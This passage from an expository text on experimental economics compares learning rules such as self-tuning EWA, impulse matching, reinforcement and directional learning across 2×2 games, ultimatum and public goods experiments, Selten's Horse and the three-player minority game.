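In the journal version of *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) used the same data to test learning rules in two ways. They simulated groups in which everyone followed the same rule, and compared the average choices of these groups with those of the real groups. They also used each rule to predict a real participant's next choice from that person's history up to a given period.

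Their main contestants were impulse matching, cumulative reinforcement, a learning version of action-sampling and self-tuning experience-weighted attraction (EWA). Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Juin-Kuan Chong developed self-tuning EWA from Camerer and Ho's earlier model, which mixes reinforcement with foregone payoffs. Each action has an attraction A, which the player updates after every period:

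A(t) = [φN(t − 1)A(t − 1) + wπ] / N(t), where N(t) = φN(t − 1) + 1.

Here π is what the action earned or would have earned. The weight w is 1 for the action the player took. In these games, w is 1/2 for the other action if it would have earned at least as much as the action taken, and 0 if it would have earned less. The choice probabilities follow the same formula as in quantal response equilibrium, with attractions in place of expected payoffs.

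The factor φ determines how fast old experience fades, and it falls when opponents do something unusual. Suppose opponents have chosen Left 70 per cent of the time but chose Right in the last two periods. The squared differences between the recent and long-run frequencies add up to 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, and φ is 1 minus half this sum, or 0.51. If opponents had behaved as usual, φ would be close to 1.

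In the simulations, impulse matching came closest to the real groups' averages and action-sampling was a close second. The other two were far behind, as the frequencies in two of the games show:

| | Game 1: Up | Game 1: Left | Game 4: Up | Game 4: Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impulse matching** | 0.063 | 0.574 | 0.259 | 0.714 |
| **Action-sampling** | 0.095 | 0.710 | 0.295 | 0.711 |
| **Cumulative reinforcement** | 0.121 | 0.345 | 0.190 | 0.587 |
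| **Self-tuning EWA** | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.548 |
| **Observed** | 0.079 | 0.690 | 0.286 | 0.736 |

(The article also lists the observed frequency of Up in game 3 as 0.163, where Selten and Chmura had printed 0.198. This puts the impulse balance prediction of 0.161 almost exactly on target and makes Nash equilibrium's error larger.)

Players who followed self-tuning EWA chose almost at random. In their 2008 discussion paper, Chmura and colleagues suggested that this was because they had fitted a single λ to all twelve games. In the journal version, fitting λ separately for each game reduced the average squared distance only from 0.081 to 0.079, which rules out that explanation.

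Their tables suggest a different reason. With λ = 0, when the simulated players ignore their attractions and toss a coin, the distance from real behaviour is 0.097. It falls slightly to its minimum of 0.081 at λ = 0.28, then rises to 0.39 at λ = 1. The best fit is therefore a value at which the players hardly respond to their attractions. Chmura and colleagues think the simulated players mislead one another, because each adjusts to a history unlike the real one and so creates more unrealistic history for the rest.

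### Does repeating the last choice predict best?

For individual predictions, Chmura and colleagues gave each rule a score every period. If a rule assigned probability p to the action the person actually took, it scored

2p − p² − (1 − p)².

A confident correct prediction scores 1, a confident wrong one scores −1, and a prediction of 50:50 always scores 0.5.

In the discussion paper, the best predictor was inertia, the rule that people repeat their last choice. It scored highest in 90 of the 108 groups and tied for first with reinforcement in nine more. Chmura and colleagues called this result devastating at first glance and concluded that the learning rules did not really describe individuals.

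The journal version ranks the models very differently, although it uses the same data and scoring formula. Self-tuning EWA comes first, followed by impulse matching, reinforcement and action-sampling. Inertia comes last, below even random guessing. People repeated their last choice 74 per cent of the time, so inertia scores about 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 for guessing. This supports the later result, and the earlier ranking was probably a mistake.

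Inertia scores poorly because it always predicts a repeated choice with certainty, and the scoring formula heavily penalises certain predictions that prove wrong. But inertia was still an important part of how people played. They repeated their choices more often than the roughly 60 per cent expected if everyone had drawn each choice independently at the average frequencies for their game and role. The difference may partly reflect individuals favouring different strategies, but Chmura and colleagues also found that repetition became more common over time. They suggest adding inertia to the learning rules.

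Self-tuning EWA averaged 0.637. A version without a fitted parameter scored 0.624 and still beat impulse matching, so the parameter does not explain the rule's success. The rule does well here but badly in the simulations because here it receives a real history every period, so its errors can't accumulate.

A more demanding benchmark predicts the observed average frequencies in every period, without using the person's history. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse matching did significantly better than this benchmark. They are also the only two of the four rules that respond directly to the payoff of the better alternative. Reinforcement, which does not use foregone payoffs, did no better than the fixed frequencies, and action-sampling did worse.

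This is evidence that foregone payoffs affect people's choices, and the success of self-tuning EWA suggests that received payoffs matter too. That fits Camerer and Ho's earlier estimate that people give foregone payoffs about half the weight of received ones. But the contest included no rule that repeats satisfactory actions and abandons unsatisfactory ones, so we cannot tell from its results whether aspiration-based reinforcement or trial-and-error learning would have done better.

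People may also differ in which rule they follow. Self-tuning EWA best described 47 per cent of participants, impulse matching 23 per cent, inertia 13 per cent, and reinforcement and action-sampling about 8 per cent each. Chmura and colleagues warn that these shares depend on which rules are compared. For instance, if a similar rule were added, it might become the best description of many participants now assigned to impulse matching, even though impulse matching would still describe them as well as before.

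### Demands in the ultimatum game

In the twelve games, a player who chose wrongly usually had both a low payoff and a higher foregone one. The ultimatum game separates the two more clearly, because a proposer whose demand is accepted has earned something but might have earned more by demanding more. Learning direction theory therefore predicts a higher demand after an acceptance and a lower one after a rejection, while reinforcement learning predicts that the proposer becomes more likely to repeat an accepted demand.

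Grosskopf (2003), in *Reinforcement and Directional Learning in the Ultimatum Game with Responder Competition*, compared the usual ultimatum game with one in which a proposer faces three responders and needs only one to accept. If each responder would independently reject a certain demand half the time, all three would reject it only one time in eight. Proposers therefore have more demands accepted, which gives them many more occasions to wonder whether they could have demanded more.

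Demands started at similar levels in the two games but became significantly higher with three responders. Reinforcement would eventually raise demands too, because higher demands are more profitable when rejections are rare. But Grosskopf found that demands in the two games diverged through round-to-round changes that were consistent with directional learning and that accumulated reinforcement could not explain. She concluded that a good model should combine directional learning with reinforcement.

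Her experiment changed the competition between responders, not what proposers learned about their decisions, so proposers may also have raised their demands because they understood that responders were competing. The auctions in Bari varied only the feedback, so they are stronger evidence about hindsight itself.

### Learning inside a black box

In *Learning in a Black Box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) studied how people learn in a public goods game when they cannot work out what other choices would have earned them. Participants repeatedly chose how much to contribute without knowing what the game was or seeing anyone else's choices or earnings. In other conditions they received more information, up to a full description of the game.

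People were more likely to change their contribution after their payoff fell than after it rose. After raising their contribution, they tended to raise it further if they had earned more and to lower it if they had earned less.

The first pattern resembles aspiration-based and trial-and-error learning, with the previous payoff as the standard. A later version of the study, also called *Learning in a black box*, interprets it as strong confirmation that people search differently depending on whether their payoffs rise, fall or stay the same. Under Young's more specific rule, a content player should wait through one bad round and start searching only after a second. A general tendency to change after a fall in payoff does not confirm this delay. The second pattern is directional learning based on changes in one's own payoff, as in Nax and Perc's model.

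Both patterns persisted when people had full information, which is harder to explain with foregone payoffs. Suppose four players have ten tokens each, and every token in the common pool pays 0.4 to each player. One player contributes 4 while the others contribute 12 in total, and earns 6 + 0.4 × 16 = 12.4. In the next round, the same player contributes 6 while the others contribute 20 in total, and earns 4 + 0.4 × 26 = 14.4. A player who follows changes in their own payoff will now contribute more, while one who looks at foregone payoffs will see that contributing nothing would have earned 18 and will contribute less.

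But with full information, reciprocity is a third possible explanation for some of this behaviour. This player's payoff rose because the others gave more, and people who like to return generosity would also respond by giving more. Since a player's payoff rises and falls with the others' contributions, reciprocity and payoff-based learning often predict the same change. In the black box, people cannot respond to generosity they don't see, so the patterns there must come from payoffs.

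Nax and colleagues report that play approached the Nash equilibrium at about the same rate with full information as with none. If people had used foregone payoffs whenever they could, those with full information should have stopped contributing sooner. They may have ignored foregone payoffs, or reciprocity may have offset the effect of those payoffs on their contributions.

The black-box results show that people can learn without knowing their foregone payoffs, while the results from the auctions and the ultimatum game suggest that people use this information when they can. These findings are compatible if people rely on whatever feedback they have. The experiments don't settle how much weight people give each comparison when all of them are available.

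### An experiment that would separate the rules

A cleaner test would vary the received payoff and the foregone payoff independently, and would leave out other people, whose generosity or reputation could affect choices. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options. In each round, a computer draws one of four payoff pairs (0 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4) and randomly assigns one payoff to each option. After choosing, the person sees both payoffs.

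Both options pay 2 on average, so an aspiration level that follows past payoffs should stay near 2. Either option can pay 0, so the security level is 0 and no payoff counts as a loss. This matters because loss aversion complicated the comparison of the five equilibria. The informative rounds are those in which the person receives 3 or 1:

| Payoff received | Other option's payoff | Learning direction theory | Aspiration level of 2 | Cumulative reinforcement |
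|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4 | Switch | Stay | Stay |
| **3** | 2 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| **1** | 2 | Switch | Switch | Stay, but less strongly |
| **1** | 0 | Stay | Switch | Stay, but less strongly |

The entries are tendencies, so researchers would compare how often people switch in each row. If foregone payoffs matter, people should switch more often in the first row than in the second, although they received 3 in both. If aspirations matter, people should switch more often in the fourth row than in the second, although they made the better choice in both. Reinforcement could also produce some of the difference between the fourth and second rows, because a payoff of 1 strengthens a choice less than a payoff of 3. But only a payoff below an aspiration should make people less likely to repeat a choice than they were before.

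Researchers could check this by hiding the other option's payoff from half the participants. Among these participants, any difference between the first two rows should disappear, while the effect of aspirations should remain. Researchers could test Young's rule by comparing how often people switch after one disappointing payoff and after two in a row. They could also distinguish learning direction theory from best response to the whole record by looking at rounds in which the option that just paid less still has the higher average.

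Each of the four cases would come up in one round out of eight, or about 25 times per person in 200 rounds. That should be enough to estimate roughly how each participant responds and whether the people who look at foregone payoffs are the same ones who follow aspirations.

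## Do groups of three or more players reach Nash equilibrium?

Experiments with three or more players give little support to the idea that groups stop adjusting only at a Nash equilibrium. Some groups settle on outcomes that are not equilibria, and others match an equilibrium only on average. We might expect groups to stop only at an equilibrium if their members learn from foregone payoffs, because such people keep adjusting as long as another choice would have paid more. One possible reason for the experimental results is that people never quite stop making mistakes.

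### Directional learning with errors

Learning direction theory does not predict how far people will move or how often they will move the wrong way. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, filled both gaps. In their model, each player i chooses a number xᵢ, such as a bid or a contribution, and adjusts it continuously. Over a short time dt, it changes by

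dxᵢ = πᵢ′(xᵢ) dt + σ dwᵢ.

Here πᵢ(x) is the player's expected payoff from choosing x, and πᵢ′ is its slope. When the slope is positive, a slightly higher choice would raise the expected payoff, and the player tends to move up. The second term is a random error, and σ sets its size. Mistakes are rare where payoffs rise steeply, because the first term dominates, but players move mostly at random where payoffs are nearly flat.

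As in Selten's theory, foregone payoffs determine the direction of adjustment, but the player averages them over the choices the others tend to make instead of considering only the choices made in the last period. Anderson and colleagues had in mind experiments with changing opponents, where the last opponent's choice is a poor guide to the next one's.

With errors of this kind, nobody ever stops moving. The overall distribution of choices can still settle down, in the way that the density of a gas can be steady while its molecules move. Let f(x) be the density of a player's choices at x. Higher payoffs carry choices upward past x at the rate π′(x)f(x). Errors carry them from crowded regions to emptier ones, which means downward past x at the rate μf′(x), where μ = σ²/2. The distribution is at rest when the two flows cancel:

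μf′(x) = π′(x)f(x), and therefore f(x) = K e^(π(x)/μ),

where K is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. This is the formula from quantal response equilibrium, with λ = 1/μ. The expected payoffs depend on what the others do, so all the players' distributions have to fit together. When they do, the result is a logit equilibrium.

A logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium only as errors become very small. Anderson and colleagues point out that laboratory estimates of the error parameter μ are significantly above zero, so they would not expect people to reach Nash equilibrium even after behaviour has settled.

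The difference can be large when the Nash equilibrium is at the edge of what players can choose. In a linear public goods game with ten tokens each, contributing nothing is dominant, so Nash equilibrium predicts zero contributions and mistakes can only raise them. If a contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner, contributing it lowers the owner's payoff by 0.6, and the density of contributions is proportional to e^(−0.6x/μ). With μ = 1, the average contribution is 1.6 tokens. If the return rises to 0.8, each contributed token lowers the owner's payoff by only 0.2, and the average rises to 3.4.

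### Potential games

A rest point is of little use if players never get there. Anderson and colleagues proved that noisy directional learners do get there in potential games. These are games with a single function V of everyone's choices that satisfies

∂V/∂xᵢ = ∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ for every player i.

In other words, whenever one player makes a small change, V changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Players who each pursue their own payoff are then all climbing the same hill. Without errors, each player moves at a speed equal to the slope of his or her payoff, so V changes at the rate

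dV/dt = Σ (∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ)²,

which is never negative. V keeps rising until nobody can gain by a small change. This may be only a local Nash equilibrium, from which a large change would still pay.

When players make errors, expected potential can fall, because some mistakes lower it. Anderson and colleagues therefore add to it μ times the entropy of each player's choices, a measure of how spread out they are. They show that this sum never falls as players adjust, and since it cannot rise without limit, play must converge to a logit equilibrium. If there are several, the starting point determines which one players reach.

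The linear public goods game, the minimum-effort game discussed below, and Cournot competition with linear demand are all potential games. Jordan's three-player matching pennies, which Hart and Mas-Colell use in their impossibility proof, is not a potential game. In Jordan's game, player 1's incentives depend on player 2's choice, but player 2's incentives do not depend on player 1's choice, so no single function can reproduce both players' incentives.

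### How much effort will a team make?

In the minimum-effort game, each of n players chooses an effort xᵢ and earns

πᵢ = min(x₁, …, xₙ) − cxᵢ,

where the cost c is between 0 and 1. Any effort is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who does one unit more pays c for nothing, and a player who does one unit less saves c but loses 1. None of this depends on the exact cost or on the size of the team, so the concept of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect more effort when effort is cheap.

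The logit equilibrium does depend on c, the cost of effort. With two players, efforts from 0 to 10 and μ = 1, the average effort is 7.8 if c = 0.25 and 2.2 if c = 0.75. When c is low, players lose less payoff by doing too much than by doing too little, so errors are mostly upward. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2002), in *The Logit Equilibrium*, report that people in coordination games and similar experiments often respond to such differences in the payoff lost by deviating.

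The potential function also reveals the effect of group size. For this game

V = min(x₁, …, xₙ) − c(x₁ + … + xₙ),

which equals (1 − nc)x if everyone chooses x. Anderson and colleagues had shown in earlier work that the game has only one logit equilibrium, so when errors are rare, players end up near the highest value of V. That is the highest possible effort if nc is below 1, and the lowest if nc is above 1. With c = 0.25, two players would climb to the top and eight would sink to the bottom, because in a larger team somebody is more likely to slip and waste everyone else's effort.

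The basic weakest-link game that Goerg and colleagues studied has the same structure. Raising the lowest contribution by one unit returns two, which is equivalent to c = 0.5. With four players, nc is 2, so noisy directional learners with small errors would end up contributing almost nothing wherever they started. Under impulse response, players stop changing their contributions once these are equal, but errors would keep making them unequal again.

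The experiment favours impulse response over logit equilibrium. Logit equilibrium predicts that contributions approach zero in all three versions of the game as errors become rare, but they averaged 22 and 38 in the two variants of the basic game. Goerg and colleagues add that the predictions are still too low at typical intermediate error levels. However, the groups played only two blocks of ten rounds, which may have been too few for errors to reduce contributions.

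Average contributions cannot show whether the groups reached a Nash equilibrium, because equilibrium in the basic game requires equal contributions. Goerg and colleagues found that the groups followed varied paths and that no single point attracted them all. In all 24 groups, players changed their contributions toward the best response in hindsight more often than away from it. Goerg and colleagues calculate the probability of this happening by chance as 0.5²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. The true probability is probably higher, because a player who contributed an unusually large amount in one round is likely to be above the minimum and to contribute less in the next round, even without learning anything.

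### Selten's Horse

The most detailed test of directional learning with three players uses Selten's Horse, a game named after the shape of its diagram. Selten introduced it in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), as one of his examples in arguing that a requirement he had proposed in 1965 did not remove all the difficulties with unreached parts of a game. The requirement was that an equilibrium should prescribe sensible play in every part of a game that forms a game of its own, even a part that players never reach.

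Player 1 moves first and chooses L or R. After R, player 2 also chooses L or R. If either of them chooses L, player 3 then has to choose without knowing which of them it was. The payoffs are listed in the order of the players:

| | Player 3 chooses L | Player 3 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses L** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 chooses R, player 2 chooses L** | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
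| **Players 1 and 2 both choose R** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three players' probabilities of choosing R. The game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium:

- **Imperfect equilibria:** player 1 chooses L, player 3 chooses R, and player 2 would choose R at least a third of the time. The payoffs are 3, 2 and 2.
- **Perfect equilibria:** players 1 and 2 choose R, and player 3 would choose R at most a quarter of the time. Everyone earns 1.

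The imperfect equilibria are better for everybody, but Selten considered them unreasonable because of player 2. As long as player 1 chooses L, player 2 never gets to move, so any plan is a best response. But suppose player 1 chooses R by mistake once in a hundred plays. Player 2 then earns 4 from L and only 1 from R, and so does better by planning on L. Player 1 can then earn 4 by choosing R on purpose, so the original plans are no longer an equilibrium. The perfect equilibria are limits of equilibria in which players make such mistakes with very small probabilities. Selten called this property trembling-hand perfection.

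### Where small steps lead

To find out where directional learners would go, we need each player's expected gain from choosing R instead of L.

Player 1 earns 3p₃ on average from L. From R, player 1 earns 1 if player 2 also chooses R, and 4 if player 2 chooses L and player 3 chooses R. The gain from R is therefore p₂ + 4(1 − p₂)p₃ − 3p₃, which simplifies to

p₂ + p₃ − 4p₂p₃.

Player 2's choice matters only if player 1 has chosen R. It then brings 1 from R and 4p₃ from L, so the gain from R is

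p₁(1 − 4p₃).

Player 3 gains 2 from R if player 1 chose L, which happens with probability 1 − p₁. Player 3 loses 1 from R if player 1 chose R and player 2 chose L, which happens with probability p₁(1 − p₂). The gain from R is 2(1 − p₁) − p₁(1 − p₂), or

2 − 3p₁ + p₁p₂.

(The article by Neugebauer and colleagues prints 2p₁p₂ in place of p₁p₂. That must be a misprint, because if players 1 and 2 both choose R, it would give player 3 a gain of 1 when both choices in fact pay the same.)

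The stability theorem for potential games does not apply here. In a potential game, the effect of p₃ on player 1's gain must equal the effect of p₁ on player 3's gain. The first is 1 − 4p₂ and the second is p₂ − 3, which are equal only if p₂ is 0.8. If player 2 always chooses L, for example, R becomes more attractive to player 1 as player 3 chooses it more often, but less attractive to player 3 as player 1 chooses it more often.

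Impulse response nevertheless reaches an equilibrium. If all three players start at 0.5 and move in steps of 0.01, they take the following path:

| Period | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Player 2 moves toward L and player 3 toward R, soon followed by player 1 toward R |
| **24** | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Player 3 turns back toward L |
| **50** | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.48 | Player 3 keeps moving toward L |
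| **74** | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Player 2 turns back toward R |
| **98** | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | Player 2 keeps moving toward R |
| **174** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Nobody moves |

Player 3 turns around in period 24 because player 1 now chooses R so often that plays with payoffs of 4, 4 and 0 outweigh those with 3, 2 and 2. Player 2 turns around once player 3 chooses R less than a quarter of the time. The end point is a perfect equilibrium. (Neugebauer and colleagues put the journey at 165 periods, but their rule takes 174.)

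The small steps are essential. Neugebauer and colleagues also showed that if all three players jump to their best responses at once, their choices cycle every five steps and never settle. Young's theorem does not guarantee equilibrium here, because the game is not interdependent. Once player 1 has chosen L, player 2's choice affects nobody's payoff. But the game is weakly acyclic, so the simpler experimentation rule of Marden and colleagues would lead players to an equilibrium most of the time.

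### What people did

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten had people in Magdeburg play the game between 2010 and 2021. (Selten died in 2016, after they had analysed the shorter sessions.) Each period consisted of 100 plays, and each participant decided in how many of them to choose R, so the researchers could observe mixed strategies directly. The computer put the choices in random order and displayed how often each outcome had occurred, which gave participants a rough idea of what the other two had done.

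The experiment had three treatments with 18 independent groups each. In two of them, people in groups of nine kept their roles but played with randomly changing partners, for either 50 periods or two hours. In the third, the same three people played together for two hours. The two-hour sessions had between 111 and 230 periods, depending on how quickly people decided.

| | Strangers, 50 periods | Strangers, long | Partners, long |
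|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 162 | 162 | 54 |
| **Plays with payoffs 3, 2, 2** | 37% | 41% | 73% |
| **Plays with payoffs 1, 1, 1** | 17% | 16% | 10% |
| **All three strategies form a Nash equilibrium** | About 4% | About 3% | 20% |
| **Participants who moved in the predicted direction more often than in the opposite one** | 73% | 82% | 61% |
| **Groups in which impulse response fitted better than reinforcement** | 11 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

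Groups hardly ever played a Nash equilibrium. They often reached the outcome of the imperfect equilibria, but usually without playing equilibrium strategies, because player 2 planned to choose L. Player 2's most frequent strategy was to always choose L, which is not part of any equilibrium of this game. In every treatment, player 3 chose a perfect equilibrium strategy less than 16 per cent of the time on average, although 26 per cent of the available strategies qualified.

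### Right direction, wrong destination

Most participants changed their choices toward the best response more often than away from it. The one clear exception was the role of player 3 in the partners treatment, where only 6 of 18 participants did so. These players seldom switched from R.

The tendency was modest, however. In a draft, Neugebauer and colleagues report that 56 per cent of changes in the 50-period sessions were in the predicted direction. The share was about 70 per cent in the Bari auctions. They did not shuffle the results to estimate what share to expect by chance, so the evidence is weaker than in the studies that did.

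Neugebauer and colleagues also simulated each group, using only its first choices and the order in which people met. They describe the impulse response paths in the 50-period sessions as remarkably close to the data, and closer than those of reinforcement learning. The comparison with reinforcement learning is doubtful, because impulse response fitted better in only 11 of the 18 groups. If each rule were equally likely to fit a group better, impulse response would still win in at least 11 groups about a quarter of the time. In the draft it won in 14, but the reinforcement learning simulation there depended partly on random draws. When the researchers replaced these with average payoffs, reinforcement learning fitted better and the number fell to 11. Impulse response also fitted better in 14 of the 18 groups than a simulation whose players took steps of the same size in random directions.

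Fifty periods are also too few to test where impulse response leads. At the end of these sessions, player 2 was still moving toward L and player 3 toward R, as in the first 24 periods of the path above. Neugebauer and colleagues expected play to turn toward the perfect equilibrium in longer sessions.

Play did not reach equilibrium. In the long sessions with strangers, p₁ stayed around 0.5, p₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, and p₃ around 0.7. The share of plays in which everybody earned 1 fell from 19 per cent in the first 50 periods to 15 per cent in the last 50. The foregone payoffs were substantial. If p₁ is 0.5 and p₃ is 0.7, player 2 earns 0.9 more per play from L than from R. Under impulse response, player 2 would have kept moving toward L until p₂ reached zero.

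### Mistakes or cooperation?

One explanation is that people kept making mistakes. Neugebauer and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.00 for the long sessions with strangers. The logit equilibrium at that value has p₁ = 0.54, p₂ = 0.30 and p₃ = 0.63, which is fairly close to what these groups did. But λ was chosen to fit the same data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A λ of 1 also implies a lot of error. A player picks the worse of two strategies 27 per cent of the time even when it earns a full point less, and a point is all that each player earns per play in the perfect equilibrium. The estimates rose with experience, from 0.19 in the first ten periods to 1.07 in the last ten, but players would need a λ of about 18 to reach the perfect equilibria.

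Neugebauer and colleagues prefer the explanation that player 1 learned to keep everyone reasonably happy. Suppose player 1 chooses R exactly half the time, player 2 always chooses L and player 3 always chooses R. Player 1 then earns 3.5 on average, player 2 earns 3 and player 3 earns 1. Players 2 and 3 are playing best responses, but player 1 could earn 4 by choosing R every time. Player 3 would then earn nothing, however, and would soon switch to L. Player 1 earns more by choosing R only half the time than in any equilibrium of the game.

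In one of the partner groups in the draft, player 1 did this, choosing R in half the plays of every period, and earned more than any other player 1 among the partners. This explanation is more plausible for people who keep meeting each other than for strangers, because a stranger who holds back mostly benefits somebody else's future partners. For the strangers, the averages alone are not enough to distinguish restraint from error.

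Errors explain the partners' behavior poorly. Their estimated λ fell from 1.65 in the first ten periods to 1.17 in the last ten, which would mean they became more careless with practice. Meanwhile, p₁ approached 0 and p₃ approached 1, so most plays paid 3, 2 and 2. Reinforcement learning fitted the partners' behavior significantly better than impulse response did.

Feedback may have helped to keep them there. If player 1 chooses L in all 100 plays, player 2 never moves and nobody finds out what player 2 was planning. Player 1 cannot see that R would have brought 4, so learning direction theory gives no clear direction. The simulated players always know what R would have brought. An aspiration level between 1 and 2 would also leave all three players satisfied with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2 and dissatisfied with 1 each, but Neugebauer and colleagues did not test such a rule.

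The most informative case in the draft is a group of partners who played the perfect equilibrium for almost 100 periods. Then player 1 switched from R to L and player 3 from L to R, and they stayed with the better outcome for the remaining 40 periods. Neither could have gained by switching alone, so a rule that responds only to foregone payoffs would never have led them to switch.

### Contributions kept alive by coincidence

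Players can also leave an inefficient equilibrium together by accident. In Nax and Perc's public goods model, players respond to changes in their own payoff, so when several happen to contribute at once, each can mistake the resulting gain for an effect of their own contribution.

Suppose four players each decide whether to contribute one token, and every token in the pool pays 0.4 to each of them. A player who starts contributing loses 0.6 by doing so, but gains 0.4 for every additional token from the others. If two others happen to start in the same round, the player's payoff rises by 0.2. The player concludes that contributing is profitable and becomes more likely to do it again, although keeping the token would have brought 0.6 more.

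Such coincidences are not very common. If each of the other three players contributes half the time, the number of other contributors rises by two or more in only 7 cases out of 64, or 11 per cent. Otherwise, a player who starts contributing sees the payoff fall and correctly learns that contributing lowers it. If each token pays 0.8 instead of 0.4, one additional contributor is enough to mislead the player, which happens 34 per cent of the time. Players should therefore contribute more when the public good is more productive, as in the logit equilibrium.

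Nax and Perc relate this to how many players would have to move together for all of them to gain. They call an equilibrium k-strong if no group of up to k players can gain by changing their actions together. A Nash equilibrium only has to be 1-strong. In the example with a return of 0.4, two players who start contributing together each lose 0.2, while three each gain 0.2. Contributing nothing is therefore 2-strong but not 3-strong. When more players are needed, they happen to move together less often, and contributions are lower.

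Contributions also depend on how strongly players react to each round. If they change their probabilities only slightly, the many right lessons outweigh the few wrong ones, and contributions fall almost to the Nash equilibrium. If they react strongly, a few coincidences can raise the whole group's contributions, which then remain substantial. Nax and Perc conclude that we can explain a good deal of cooperation without assuming that people care about each other.

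People in the black-box experiments did adjust their contributions in this way. Nax and Perc's model and the logit equilibrium both predict contributions above zero. In the logit equilibrium, these come from errors that don't depend on what the others have just done, whereas in Nax and Perc's model, players should raise their contributions mainly after rounds in which others happened to raise theirs. Researchers could test this in a black-box experiment, where participants cannot knowingly return a favour.

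### Equilibrium on average

Three-player groups can also appear to be in equilibrium when few of their members are playing equilibrium strategies. In the minority game, three players each choose X or Y. A player who chooses differently from the other two earns 1, and everyone else earns 0. In each of the six pure equilibria, one player wins and neither loser can gain by switching alone. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses X half the time and wins a quarter of the time. Impulse balance predicts the same equilibria as Nash.

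In *The Minority of Three-Game*, Chmura, Güth and colleagues (2010) had 108 students in Jena play 50 rounds with changing partners. To make randomising easy, each student filled a virtual urn with 100 balls marked X or Y, and the computer drew one.

On average the urns held 49.2 X balls, and students earned 0.254 points per round, almost exactly the equilibrium values of 50 and 0.25. Individual urns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 balls. One student put in 50 of each every time, and another alternated between 100 X balls and none.

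Chmura and colleagues then compared each student's urns with the predictions of several rules. Reinforcement learning best described 29 per cent of students, self-tuning EWA and the 50:50 equilibrium strategy 24 per cent each, and impulse matching 16 per cent. Averaged over all students, these four rules fitted about equally well. Cournot adjustment and fictitious play did significantly worse, partly because they usually predict an urn with only one kind of ball, which scores badly when it is wrong. The students also showed little interest in the information these two rules require, and mainly looked up their own and their opponents' payoffs from the previous round.

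The average of 49.2 is weak evidence of learning, since any rule that treats X and Y alike would produce about the same number. Foregone payoffs would also tend to restore it. If x and y are the other two players' probabilities of choosing X, a player's expected gain from X over Y is

(1 − x)(1 − y) − xy = 1 − x − y.

When X becomes too popular, everybody gains by moving toward Y, and the average frequency of X returns to one half. This pressure does not make any individual randomise, because nobody has a reason to change if half the population always chooses X and the other half always chooses Y.

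In a fixed group of three, the same pressure would even drive players away from 50:50. If player 1's probability of choosing X drifts up to 0.6 while the others stay at 0.5, the expected payoff from X is 0.1 lower than from Y for players 2 and 3. They move toward Y, which gives player 1 a reason to choose X more often. Under impulse response, the group would end at a pure equilibrium in which player 1 alone chooses X and wins every round.
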